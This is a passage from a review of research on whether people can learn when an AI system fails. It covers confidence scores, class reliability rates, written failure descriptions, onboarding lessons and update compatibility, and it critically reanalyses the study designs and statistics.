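| Wrong, signal misleadingly high | 1.3 (0.8 to 2.3) | 2.8 (1.4 to 5.4) | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Wrong, signal rightly low | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.1) | 0.61 (0.41 to 0.89) | 0.55 (0.38 to 0.81) |

Odds exaggerate the differences, because people followed most of the AI's answers with or without a signal. In the researchers' statistical model, a 37-year-old who got eight practice cases right has about an 85% chance of following a wrong answer from the first set of four when it comes without a signal, 94% with a high confidence score and 91% with a high class rate. For the other four wrong answers, the chance is about 61% without a signal, 49% with a low confidence score and 47% with a low class rate. People were more likely to follow the AI when the signal was high and less likely when it was low, whether or not the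 signal was correct, as with the scripted labels that Fregosi and colleagues tested.

Because each set had four answers, the two effects largely cancelled out, and neither signal significantly changed how often people followed wrong answers overall. The higher scores came mainly from the 32 right answers, which people accepted more often when they saw either signal, so most of the benefit was a reduction in underreliance. The researchers chose the even split between misleading and fair signals. If the system's errors had usually come with low signals, the same behaviour would have prevented more mistakes.

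Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them somewhat more willing to follow it. Their willingness rose by roughly the same factor whether the AI was right or wrong, although the increase for wrong answers could be due to chance. This similarity is to be expected, because the stated accuracy was the same for every case.

### Whether class reliability did anything that confidence did not

Behzad and colleagues conclude that class reliability helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than confidence did. The odds in the table favor class reliability, but the differences between the two groups were not significant, and the confidence group had the higher mean score.

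The choice of cases also made it hard to find a difference between the two groups. The researchers picked people for whom both signals fell on the same side of 80%. This kept the groups comparable, but it excluded cases with a high score from a class on which the AI does badly, where a class rate could be most useful. It also excluded cases with a low score and a high class rate.

Unlike the confidence group, the class reliability group also saw the overall accuracy of 80% with every prediction, which gave them a benchmark for reading the class rate. Everyone judged the same 40 people, so each result for wrong answers depends on only four cases, and one unusual case could have had a large influence.

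Like the wording that Zhang and colleagues used, the display gave a rate, such as 82.5%, without the features that made people similar. The researchers had considered showing the path through the tree but thought it would overwhelm participants. Someone who saw a low rate therefore couldn't tell whether the AI was less accurate for the self-employed, for people over 60 or for some combination of attributes. The class rate worked like a second confidence score, which may be why people responded to the two so similarly.

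Participants received 50 rounds of feedback, so they could have learned something about the AI's weak spots whichever display they saw, but the experiment had no transfer test to show whether they did. The researchers asked participants how far they agreed, from 0 to 100, that the AI knew its own limitations and that they themselves knew how it made its suggestions. They did not ask where the AI tended to fail. They found no significant differences between groups, but their statistical model could hardly have detected any. The model allowed the effect of each condition to vary with the participant's score, so its estimate for each condition applies only to someone who got every case wrong. These estimates have standard errors of about 40 to 86 points.

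### A recommendation for clinicians

In September 2026, the same four researchers and a colleague from a Los Angeles hospital applied these findings to medicine in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026). They recommend that decision support for physicians include localised reliability signals, which describe how a system did on earlier cases resembling the current one. Their evidence is a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. The number of participants, the five conditions and the main results all match the income experiment, so the data very probably come from that experiment.

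Their first finding is that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions. The income data are consistent with this. The group that saw this figure scored 0.796, compared with 0.790, although the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points. They also claim that information about similar cases did help. That is fair when the comparison is with people who had no AI, but confidence scores helped at least as much.

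Gurney and colleagues also write that the localised signal was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". In the income data, people who saw a misleadingly high class rate followed the wrong answer more often than people who saw the answer alone. The signal looks valuable only compared with the confidence score, which raised the odds of following the wrong answer further, and the difference between the two was not significant. The claim would make more sense if the class rate had been low while the confidence was high, but the experiment excluded such cases.

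They also suggest that calibration develops through exposure rather than explanation, because participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding. But every group in the income experiment received the same amount of feedback, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of exposure. The participants were also lay people guessing incomes. Physicians may still find a class rate more useful than a confidence score, particularly if they can see which patients it covers, but these data do not support preferring it.

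### Written descriptions of where a system fails

A description can tell users which kinds of case an AI gets wrong, as well as how often. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short statements about the kinds of case on which an AI does badly. They explain that developers may not simply repair a known weakness because repairing one fault in a neural network can cause others, and the extra training data may be expensive or hard to get. A description can help users in the meantime, though someone has to revise it whenever the model changes.

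The researchers recruited 225 crowd workers for three tasks: telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, labeling satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had an AI's answers and 25 had its answers with descriptions. They excluded 16 people, mostly for failing an attention check.

Each participant judged 30 items. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items from one weak group and one of five from another. For items from the weak groups, people in the third condition saw a sentence such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time".

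| Task | Weak groups | Gain in overall accuracy over working alone | Effect of descriptions within the weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | Significant only with descriptions (6 to 22 points) | None detected |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | None detected | None detected |
| Birds | Two wrens; two woodpeckers | Significant only with descriptions (0 to 16 points) | Better on woodpeckers |

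People who saw the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answers. Each group was small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The clearest effect was on the two woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes, while people who also saw the warning did no worse than those working alone.

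In the hotel review task, participants didn't use all the information in the warnings. There were only two possible answers, so a participant who learned that the AI was 20% accurate on a kind of review could have reversed its answer and been right 80% of the time. Someone who did this for both groups of reviews where the AI was weak, and followed it elsewhere, would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, compared with 22 for always following it. Participants averaged fewer than 22 in every condition. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know what to do with the warning. Their example description for such a task, "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", leaves the user to work out what type that is.

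People were about 90% accurate on satellite images without help. They could already see the AI's mistakes and had little to gain from a warning. A description seems most useful when users would miss the error on their own but can correct it once they know to look.

Cabrera and colleagues had expected all the benefit to come from the weak groups. They concluded that people with descriptions also relied more on the AI for the 20 ordinary items, where it was nearly always right, although they report no significant difference on those items between people with and without descriptions in any of the tasks. The effect is still plausible, because people who saw warnings on some items may have taken the absence of a warning as a recommendation to rely on the AI.

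The researchers told everyone who received the AI's answers that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of these 30 items. They argue that this doesn't affect the comparison, because people with and without descriptions heard the same claim. But the descriptions partly corrected that claim, since they covered seven of the eight errors, so some of their benefit might disappear if the stated accuracy were true.

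The descriptions stayed on the screen whenever they applied, so the experiment did not test whether people could anticipate the AI's failures without them. Two exploratory results suggest that people may have been learning. With descriptions, accuracy rose over the 30 items by about 18 points on reviews and 9 on birds. When the researchers asked about patterns in the AI's behaviour, people in both AI conditions mentioned the groups on which it did poorly, though more of those who had seen descriptions did. One person without descriptions correctly noticed a broader pattern than either warning covered, which was that the AI usually recognised the general kind of bird but could get the subtype wrong.

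### Teaching with chosen examples

In their 2021 study, Mozannar and colleagues chose examples to teach people in advance when to hand a question to an AI. Their method assumes that users start with some habit of relying on the AI or not, apply each lesson to new cases close enough to the example, and otherwise keep to their habit. A radius around the example determines which cases are close enough. A good radius is wide enough to cover many cases but narrow enough that the same advice suits them.

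The algorithm builds the set of examples one at a time. At each step, it adds the example and radius that would most reduce the errors of such a learner. If every case within a radius calls for the same decision, the researchers prove that

L(D<sub>m</sub>) ≤ (1 − 1/e) L(D*) + (1/e) L(∅),

where L is the learner's loss, D<sub>m</sub> the chosen set of examples, D* the best possible set and ∅ no teaching at all. Since 1 − 1/e is about 0.63, the chosen set achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible improvement. The proof is about an idealised learner. In simulations, the method lost much of its advantage when the algorithm did not know which cases the person found hard, and the experiment with real people ran without this information.

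In that experiment, crowd workers answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The researchers grouped the passages into 11 topics, such as music, politics and soccer, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty workers went through nine teaching examples, each from a different topic. After answering a question, they saw the right answer and the AI's answer, then two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of the topic. Finally, they wrote down a lesson in their own words.

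The test had 15 new questions. For each one, workers either answered it themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing the AI's answer or getting feedback. This is close to a transfer test and measures anticipation directly, although workers could still read their own lessons at the side of the screen and had learned from class descriptions instead of confidence scores.

Of the 50 workers, 25 drew the right lessons, 14 wrote something too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. For example, "AI is good at people" was too broad when the AI was good only at musicians. Bansal and colleagues describe similar over-generalised mental models, but theirs extend a failure instead of a strength. A second group of 50 studied examples chosen by an existing method that highlights influential words, and only 14 of them drew the right lessons.

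People who drew the right lessons made little use of them. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so workers who handed questions over at random would have got a right answer 46.7% of the time. When taught workers let the AI answer, it was right 50.7% of the time (46.0% to 55.4%), rising to 53.4% (46.7% to 60.1%) for those with accurate lessons. A worker who knew the topics and acted on that knowledge would have reached 100%. According to the published averages, workers with accurate lessons handed over about 61% of the questions the AI would have got right and 47% of those it would have got wrong. The researchers note that people often didn't follow their own written advice.

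Another 50 workers had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The table compares the groups on a score from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

| Group | All questions | Questions given to the AI | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen examples, AI's answer hidden | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| Older method, AI's answer hidden | 52.9 | 48.1 | 56.9 |
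| No teaching, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |

Taught workers did better on the questions they kept, and matched the untaught workers overall even though only the untaught workers saw the AI's answers. It is hard to tell how much of this came from teaching, because the experiment had no untaught group that worked without the AI's answers. Taught workers who wrote accurate lessons scored 9 points higher overall than the other taught workers, but the experiment did not assign them to write accurate lessons, so they may have been more careful readers.

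The nine examples left out two of the 11 topics. On those two topics, the AI answers that the taught workers accepted scored 43, plus or minus 17. This range is too wide to show whether people could apply what they learned to topics they had not studied.

### Teaching with rules that software writes

Since half of the workers had failed to describe the AI's weak areas, members of the same group had software write the descriptions. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, proceed in four steps:

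1. They record how people do the task alone, and when people choose to use the AI without any training.
2. An algorithm searches for groups of similar cases in which people would make fewer errors if they changed that habit. The gain from a group is the sum, over its cases, of the loss under the old habit minus the loss under the new rule.
3. A language model describes each group from examples inside and outside it. The software then finds an outside case that fits the description well and an inside case that fits it badly, and asks for a better description.
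4. Users work through an example from each group. They learn whether they and the AI were right, then see the rule, the accuracy of people and the AI on the group, and a gallery of its cases. They repeat the lessons they got wrong.

In one example of the third step, the group consists of pictures of empty highways at night. The first description does not mention that there are no cars, because the captions include cars only when they are present. After the software adds a busy city street as a counterexample, the description mentions clear roads.

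The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks, deciding whether blurred road pictures showed a traffic light and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Most conditions had about 50 participants, who judged 20 pictures or answered 15 questions. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, gave the advice on the exam questions.

| Condition | Traffic lights: % right | Exam questions: % right |
|---|---|---|
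| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| With lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| With lessons and a recommendation on each case | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| With recommendations but no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| With simpler lessons on groups from an older method | 80.4 | not tested |

On traffic lights, people given the lessons were 5.4 points more accurate than people with the AI alone, a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .042). They also used the AI's answer more often, on 26% of pictures compared with 17%, and decided about two seconds faster. There is weaker evidence that these particular lessons mattered, since people given them were only 2.2 points more accurate than people given the simpler lessons, a difference well within chance. When the people given these lessons also saw a recommendation on each picture that fell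 into one of the groups, their accuracy was no longer significantly above that of people with the AI alone.

All participants who used the AI first saw a card showing its accuracy on several classes of picture, then saw its confidence score on each picture. The comparison therefore measures what lessons add to these two signals. The card was of limited use. The AI was right on 90% of pictures with more than five traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four and 86% of those with none, but someone trying to decide whether a blurred picture contains a traffic light cannot tell which of these classes it belongs to. For classes that people could recognise, such as daytime pictures or those with few pedestrians, accuracy was 75% to 83%, close to the overall 78%.

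The lessons were no longer on the screen when people judged the new pictures, so those who benefited must have remembered something. But they could still see the AI's answer and its confidence score, so they may have learned to foresee where the AI would fail, or only to make better use of the display. Testing people without the answer and the score would have distinguished the two. Mozannar and colleagues also asked people how they had decided when to rely on the AI, and used a language model to summarise the replies. Those who had taken the lessons more often mentioned outside factors such as the type of road and the presence of cars. This is consistent with having learned to foresee failures, but the researchers call the analysis informal.

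On the exam questions, the lessons made no detectable difference. Recommendations without lessons lowered accuracy by about 5 points and added 6 seconds per question, though the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant after correction (p = .10). The AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so following it was usually right, and a rule about when to follow it could help only a little. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and in many of these it wrote that it could not determine which option was right. The researchers suspect that people could already tell from such remarks when to doubt it.

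## Whether people can learn and predict a system's failures

A confidence score can teach people where a system fails only if they can learn patterns of failure. Researchers have tested this by showing people which cases a system gets right and wrong, usually without any score, and then asking how they expect it to perform on other cases.

### Learning from outcomes alone

To study how people learn an AI's error boundary, Bansal and colleagues used a game set on an assembly line. Crowd workers had to decide whether each object was defective. An AI named Marvin gave its answer first, and the worker either accepted it or pressed a "compute" button that always found the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents when Marvin was right and cost 16 cents when it was wrong, while computing earned nothing. If Marvin has a probability *p* of being right about an object, accepting earns an average of

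4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents,

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8.

The software generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could see a few features, such as colour, shape and size, and learn from their gains and losses which objects Marvin got wrong. Accepting an answer therefore meant predicting that Marvin would be right about that kind of object, so the game measures anticipation, although workers received feedback throughout and never faced a separate test.

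Each condition had 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players. This probably also removed some people who tried to find the pattern and failed, so the results may overstate how well people learn. On average, the remaining workers came closer to the best possible score as the game went on.

One worker played a version in which Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles. She kept accepting its answers on small blue ones and lost money on several. She eventually learned to override those too, but then accepted a wrong answer on another small red circle. After that loss she overrode Marvin on all small circles and made no more mistakes. Her early mental model was over-fitted because it included colour, which had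 nothing to do with the errors. The researchers inferred her beliefs from her choices, so the late mistake could also have been a memory lapse.

### What makes failures easier to learn

Bansal and colleagues call an error boundary parsimonious if it has a simple description. They built their boundaries from literals, which are single feature values such as "red", joined by "and" into conjunctions. Workers scored higher when Marvin failed on one conjunction, such as "red and square", than when it failed on either of two, such as "red and square" or "small and circular".

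Adding literals to a single conjunction raised workers' scores instead of lowering them. The researchers attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. But higher scores do not show that workers understood the boundary better, since a narrower rule may have given them fewer errors to avoid. A companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), reports that workers learn a boundary more easily when it has fewer literals.

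Scores generally fell as workers saw more features of each object, partly because the number of possible patterns grows quickly. There are 12 possible rules of the form "small and circular" when objects have three features that each take two values, and 60 when they have six.

An error boundary is stochastic if the system sometimes departs from the rule. Bansal and colleagues varied how often Marvin was wrong about objects in the failure region, meaning those that fitted the description, and about objects outside it. The table also shows how much accepting an answer would earn on average.

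| Errors inside the region | Errors outside | Accepting inside | Accepting outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

When all of Marvin's errors fell inside the region, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time and reached 100%. When Marvin was also wrong on 15% of the objects outside it, that share stayed close to 50%.

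Learning is harder when the system errs both inside and outside the failure region, because a single wrong answer does not show that an object belongs to the region. But the payoffs also gave these workers less reason to learn. Accepting an answer outside the region earned only 1 cent on average, so one mistaken acceptance inside it cancelled the gains from 13 outside it. The experiment therefore does not show whether the workers were confused or reasonably cautious.

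Many real systems make errors in both classes of case. The document reader gets half of the handwritten forms and a tenth of the typed ones wrong, which is a weaker contrast than Marvin's. The clerk has some advantages over the workers, since handwriting is easy to notice and she may see thousands of forms. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on mental models in human-AI teams, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

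Marvin never displayed its confidence, so the game gives a baseline for how people learn from outcomes alone. Confidence scores could in principle speed up this learning, though Bansal and colleagues did not test this. In the condition with errors on both sides, perfectly informative scores would have been 0.15 inside the region and 0.85 outside, and a worker could have found the pattern from a handful of objects without waiting for Marvin to be wrong.

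### When an update changes the failures

When a developer improves a system, what users have learned about it can become wrong. In the companion paper, Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and the doctor doesn't know this.

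The researchers tested this in a version of the assembly-line game with 150 rounds. At round 75, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group of workers, the error boundary stayed the same. For another, the update introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might have failed on blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares afterwards. For a third group, the update removed some errors but introduced others.

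Workers scored higher after the update that introduced no new errors. After the update that introduced new errors, workers had to learn a new boundary, so they scored lower than those whose Marvin stayed at 80%.

For example, a worker who knows the original boundary accepts 80 of every 100 answers, all of them right, and earns $3.20. If all 15 errors after the update fall on objects she has learned to trust, and she doesn't change her behaviour, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones. She earns $2.60 from the right answers and loses $2.40 on the wrong ones, so her income falls to $0.20 even though Marvin has become more accurate.

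Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right).

A high C does not rule out the doctor's problem. Suppose one patient in ten is elderly, and all the new version's errors are on elderly patients whom the old version got right. The new version then keeps 93 of the old version's 95 correct answers per 100 patients, so C is 0.98. But it gets 20% of elderly patients wrong.

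To find out whether ordinary training produces compatible updates, the researchers trained classifiers on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The classifiers predicted whether convicts would reoffend, whether borrowers would default and whether hospital patients would die. The larger training set always improved the area under the ROC curve, but C ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest value came from a simple model of hospital deaths. If the first version of that model was right more than about 63% of the time, a C of 0.40 means that the second version got fewer cases right overall, even though it ranked patients better. Part of the incompatibility may therefore have come from the cutoff between predicting death and predicting survival.

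The remedy they propose adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L<sub>c</sub> = L + λ × D

L is the usual loss. D is the same loss counted only on cases the old version got right, so mistakes on those cases weigh 1 + λ times as much as other mistakes. On the three prediction tasks, moderate values of λ made updates more compatible and reduced performance only slightly, but high compatibility could reduce it much more.

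Confidence scores might also reduce the harm from an update, because the new version would produce new scores. A doctor who saw low scores on elderly patients would have a warning that her old rule no longer held, provided the scores were accurate for those patients in particular. The game did not test this because it did not include confidence scores.

### Expecting one general ability

People start the assembly-line game with no opinions about how an AI handles small circles, but with more familiar tasks they have expectations before they see any results. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared what people expect of an AI with what they expect of another person.

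In one study, 203 crowd workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions, with four sets each on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they and another player had each got right. The other player was a person for half of the participants and an AI for the rest. The researchers chose language models whose accuracy on each topic roughly matched that of the people. Two thirds of participants learned the true scores after each estimate. Since each set covered one topic, participants were in effect making their own estimates of reliability for each class of question.

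Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. With feedback, they adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

To see whether participants recognised particular strengths, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It explains a test score by the difference between a person's ability and the difficulty of the test:

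θ<sub>ij</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub> − *d*<sub>j</sub>

Here *a*<sub>i</sub> is the ability of person *i*, *d*<sub>j</sub> is the difficulty of question set *j*, and a higher θ means a higher expected score. Kelly and colleagues applied this model to the scores participants attributed to the other player, so *a* and *d* represented perceived ability and difficulty. They fitted one version with a single ability for each player and another with a separate ability for each topic, then used both to predict estimates they had held back.

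The version with separate abilities predicted participants' estimates better. For AI players, it assigned a typical probability of about 18% to the estimates they made, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for random guessing. People can therefore learn that an AI is better at some topics than at others.

Participants expected the AIs' abilities on different topics to be much more alike than they were. These abilities were about as closely related in the AIs as in people, but participants thought they were considerably more closely related in the AIs, even after seeing the scores. Those who worked with the less accurate AIs at first overestimated them overall but underestimated them on mathematics and video games. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, including the two where they were already too low. Their estimates for the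 different topics were still too close together at the end.

Someone who thinks of an AI as having one general ability will over-generalise from both its failures and its successes. A clerk who learns that a document reader did badly on handwriting may also trust it less on typed forms. But participants had only four results per topic to learn from, and might have kept improving with more. The study also used trivia questions and language models from before 2023, so it does not show what people now expect of AI in their own work.

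### From one answer to other questions

Kelly and colleagues gave people scores on whole sets of questions. Language model users more often see single answers and have to guess from them what else the model can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) represents how people make this guess with a "human generalization function", *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), which is a person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to another question, *x*′.

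They give an example in which a more capable model produces worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no errors. The same user may conclude that the second model is good at mathematics in general and give it all three subjects. If each subject has the same number of questions, a third of the second model's answers will be wrong.

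To measure how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 responses to pairs of questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models. Respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to another question and could revise the estimate. Respondents didn't change their estimates for most random pairs, so the researchers increasingly chose pairs for which they expected a change.

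People revised their beliefs in a pattern that software could learn. BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted the revisions best. Given a random pair of questions that changed someone's belief and a random pair that did not, it scored the former higher about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. BERT's predictions also indicate that people respond more strongly to mistakes. The average predicted probability of revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a mistake on a simple question about colours would lower expectations on a hard chemistry question, but a right answer would barely raise them.

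Language models do not always fit these expectations. The researchers found cases in which people saw the open model Llama-2 70B answer one question correctly and became more confident that it would get another right, but it got that one wrong. In one case, the model worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. In another, it kept track of players who swapped positions in a soccer match but failed on an almost identical problem.

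To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored each question pair by

ℓ<sub>α</sub> = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the belief that BERT predicts for a person. The score is high when people expect right answers to questions the model gets right and wrong answers to questions it gets wrong. A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers and represents a user who delegates a question only if her belief is at least α/(1 + α). The researchers divided the result by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1. Four of the eight models they compared are in the table.

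| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at the 50% and 90% thresholds but worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. This is probably because when people see a more capable model give more right answers, they raise their expectations, even for questions it will get wrong.

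The evidence for a reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average of 1 − *b* over those answers. This implies that people's predicted belief in a model on questions it got wrong was only one or two percentage points higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. With a sample of 500 question pairs, much of that difference could be due to chance. Average beliefs of little more than 60% also suggest that a user who required 99% would delegate few of these questions to either model. The beliefs are BERT's predictions about people who had seen one answer, and the researchers did not observe anyone delegating work.

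No one appears to have published a replication of this study with newer models. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions than GPT-4 did, and people have had more experience with them, so both the models' errors and people's expectations may have changed.

Related work on later models gives mixed evidence on whether human intuitions about difficulty apply to them. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" to a Japanese quiz question, while OpenAI's GPT-4o often answered "torch". *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers against expecting models to generalise as people do, since a model may define metaphor correctly but recognise metaphors in a text poorly.

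People and models make similar mistakes on some everyday problems. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that both did well when asked what happens to soup on a stove, but poorly when the soup was on a table and the right answer was "it gets colder". On such problems, a user's own sense of difficulty could be a reasonable guide to where a model will fail.

*SciPredict* (2026) compares human judgement with model confidence on questions about the outcomes of scientific experiments. Experts' ratings of how difficult and how feasible each prediction was clearly tracked the models' accuracy, but the models' own confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The experts' ratings were therefore more useful for anticipating failures. However, the experts rated only the questions and did not try to predict which ones a particular model would get wrong.

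### Tests after the signal has gone

The experiments most like a transfer test used a program named Vicki that answers questions about photographs. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) lists several of Vicki's tendencies. For example, it was bad at counting, and when asked about the colour of something small, it often gave the most prominent colour in the picture.

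In a preliminary study, 88 crowd workers who had never seen Vicki's answers predicted that it would be right about 75% of the time, but it was right about 62% of the time. They expected it to do well on questions with numerical answers, including counting questions, which it was bad at.

In the main experiment, each worker saw one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 different pictures. For each picture, the worker predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, without seeing its answer. Some workers learned after each of the first 50 pictures whether Vicki had been right. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

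Workers without feedback correctly predicted whether Vicki would succeed on 62.7% of the test pictures, compared with 58.3% for always predicting success. Workers with feedback did 13.1 percentage points better. Fifty examples were therefore enough for people to learn something about Vicki's failures and apply it to new pictures. But the new pictures came with the same question, so the test does not show whether workers could predict failures on other questions.

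The researchers also tested three signals from inside the program. One was a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers, with the answers hidden. The other two were maps of the parts of the picture that most influenced its answer, one of which also showed the most influential words in the question. A later version of the study, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), added conditions in which workers saw a signal only during practice or only during the test.

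| Practice | Test | Accuracy in predicting Vicki's failures |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | No signal | 62.7% |
| Feedback | No signal | 75.8% |
| Feedback and a signal | Signal | No significant difference from feedback alone |
| No feedback | Signal | No significant difference from no feedback |
| Feedback and a signal | No signal | No significant difference from feedback alone |

The last condition was set up like a transfer test, and the signal gave no detectable benefit. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not say which of the three signals these workers saw during practice, so it may not have been confidence. No published experiment appears to have clearly shown people a system's confidence while they learned, removed it, and then measured how well they predicted failures on new cases.

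Even if the signal was confidence, this was not a strong test of whether confidence can teach people about failures. A rule that predicted success whenever Vicki's top confidence exceeded a fixed threshold was only 60% accurate, hardly better than always predicting success, so workers could not have learned much about errors from that score. A small neural network that used Vicki's probabilities for all 1,000 possible answers reached 81%, so those probabilities contained useful information that the display left out.

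The groups were also small. In the 2017 version, each signal had 14 workers, two for each of the seven questions. Even if all the workers had been equally good, chance could have produced a difference of four or five percentage points between two such groups. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the signals that weren't there.

A further experiment from 2017 shows why a transfer test is needed even when people perform well with an aid. Workers had to guess Vicki's exact answer instead of whether it would be right. Some practised on single pictures, and others on groups of 4 to 16 pictures to which Vicki had given the same answer, so that the pattern would be easier to see.

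| Practice with | Correct guesses in practice | Correct guesses in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Single pictures | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| Groups of pictures | 68.7% | 41.6% |

The groups of pictures made guessing much easier during practice, but workers who had used them did worse on single pictures afterwards. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that looking for what the pictures had in common kept these workers from learning which details of a single picture affected Vicki's answer.

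## Language models that state their confidence

Vicki answered only questions about photographs, so people who studied its mistakes knew what kind of task would come next. A language model takes on many kinds of task. Suppose the clerk at the insurance office asks a chatbot whether a policy covers a burst pipe, then has it add up a claim and draft a letter to a customer. If it is wrong about the burst pipe, she can't easily tell which of its other answers to doubt. The chatbot could be unreliable on water damage, exclusions, long documents or this insurer's wording, and probably nobody has measured its accuracy on any of these.

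It is also less clear what counts as a correct answer. If the letter makes ten statements and nine are true, a confidence score of 0.90 could describe the share of true statements or the chance that the whole letter is free of errors. The form reader returns only a date or a policy number, but a chatbot also gives fluent reasons for its answer, which may affect how much the clerk trusts the answer even if the chatbot never mentions its confidence.

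### Wrong answers without a warning

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people that show how users respond when an AI gives wrong answers without warning that they may be wrong. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, so the results describe how people behave when an AI errs but don't measure how often it errs.

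Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who could consult an AI with people who could not. They never showed a confidence signal, so their results give only a baseline for the studies that did. In one experiment, people left 44% of the questions unanswered without the AI and 3% with it. In another, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it. Across the conditions that did not pay for accuracy, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it, so some people with the AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

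### What models know and what users think they know

A model's internal probabilities may contain information about its errors that its wording does not convey. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users. They tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, on multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o on short-answer trivia questions. For multiple choice, they measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, relative to the other letters. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

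In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its usual explanation, but not its confidence score. They estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers had picked questions from across the range of model confidence, which made the models less accurate than they would be on an ordinary sample. The table gives the AUROC of the model's scores and of people's estimates, where 0.5 is chance.

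| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | AUROC of model's scores | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
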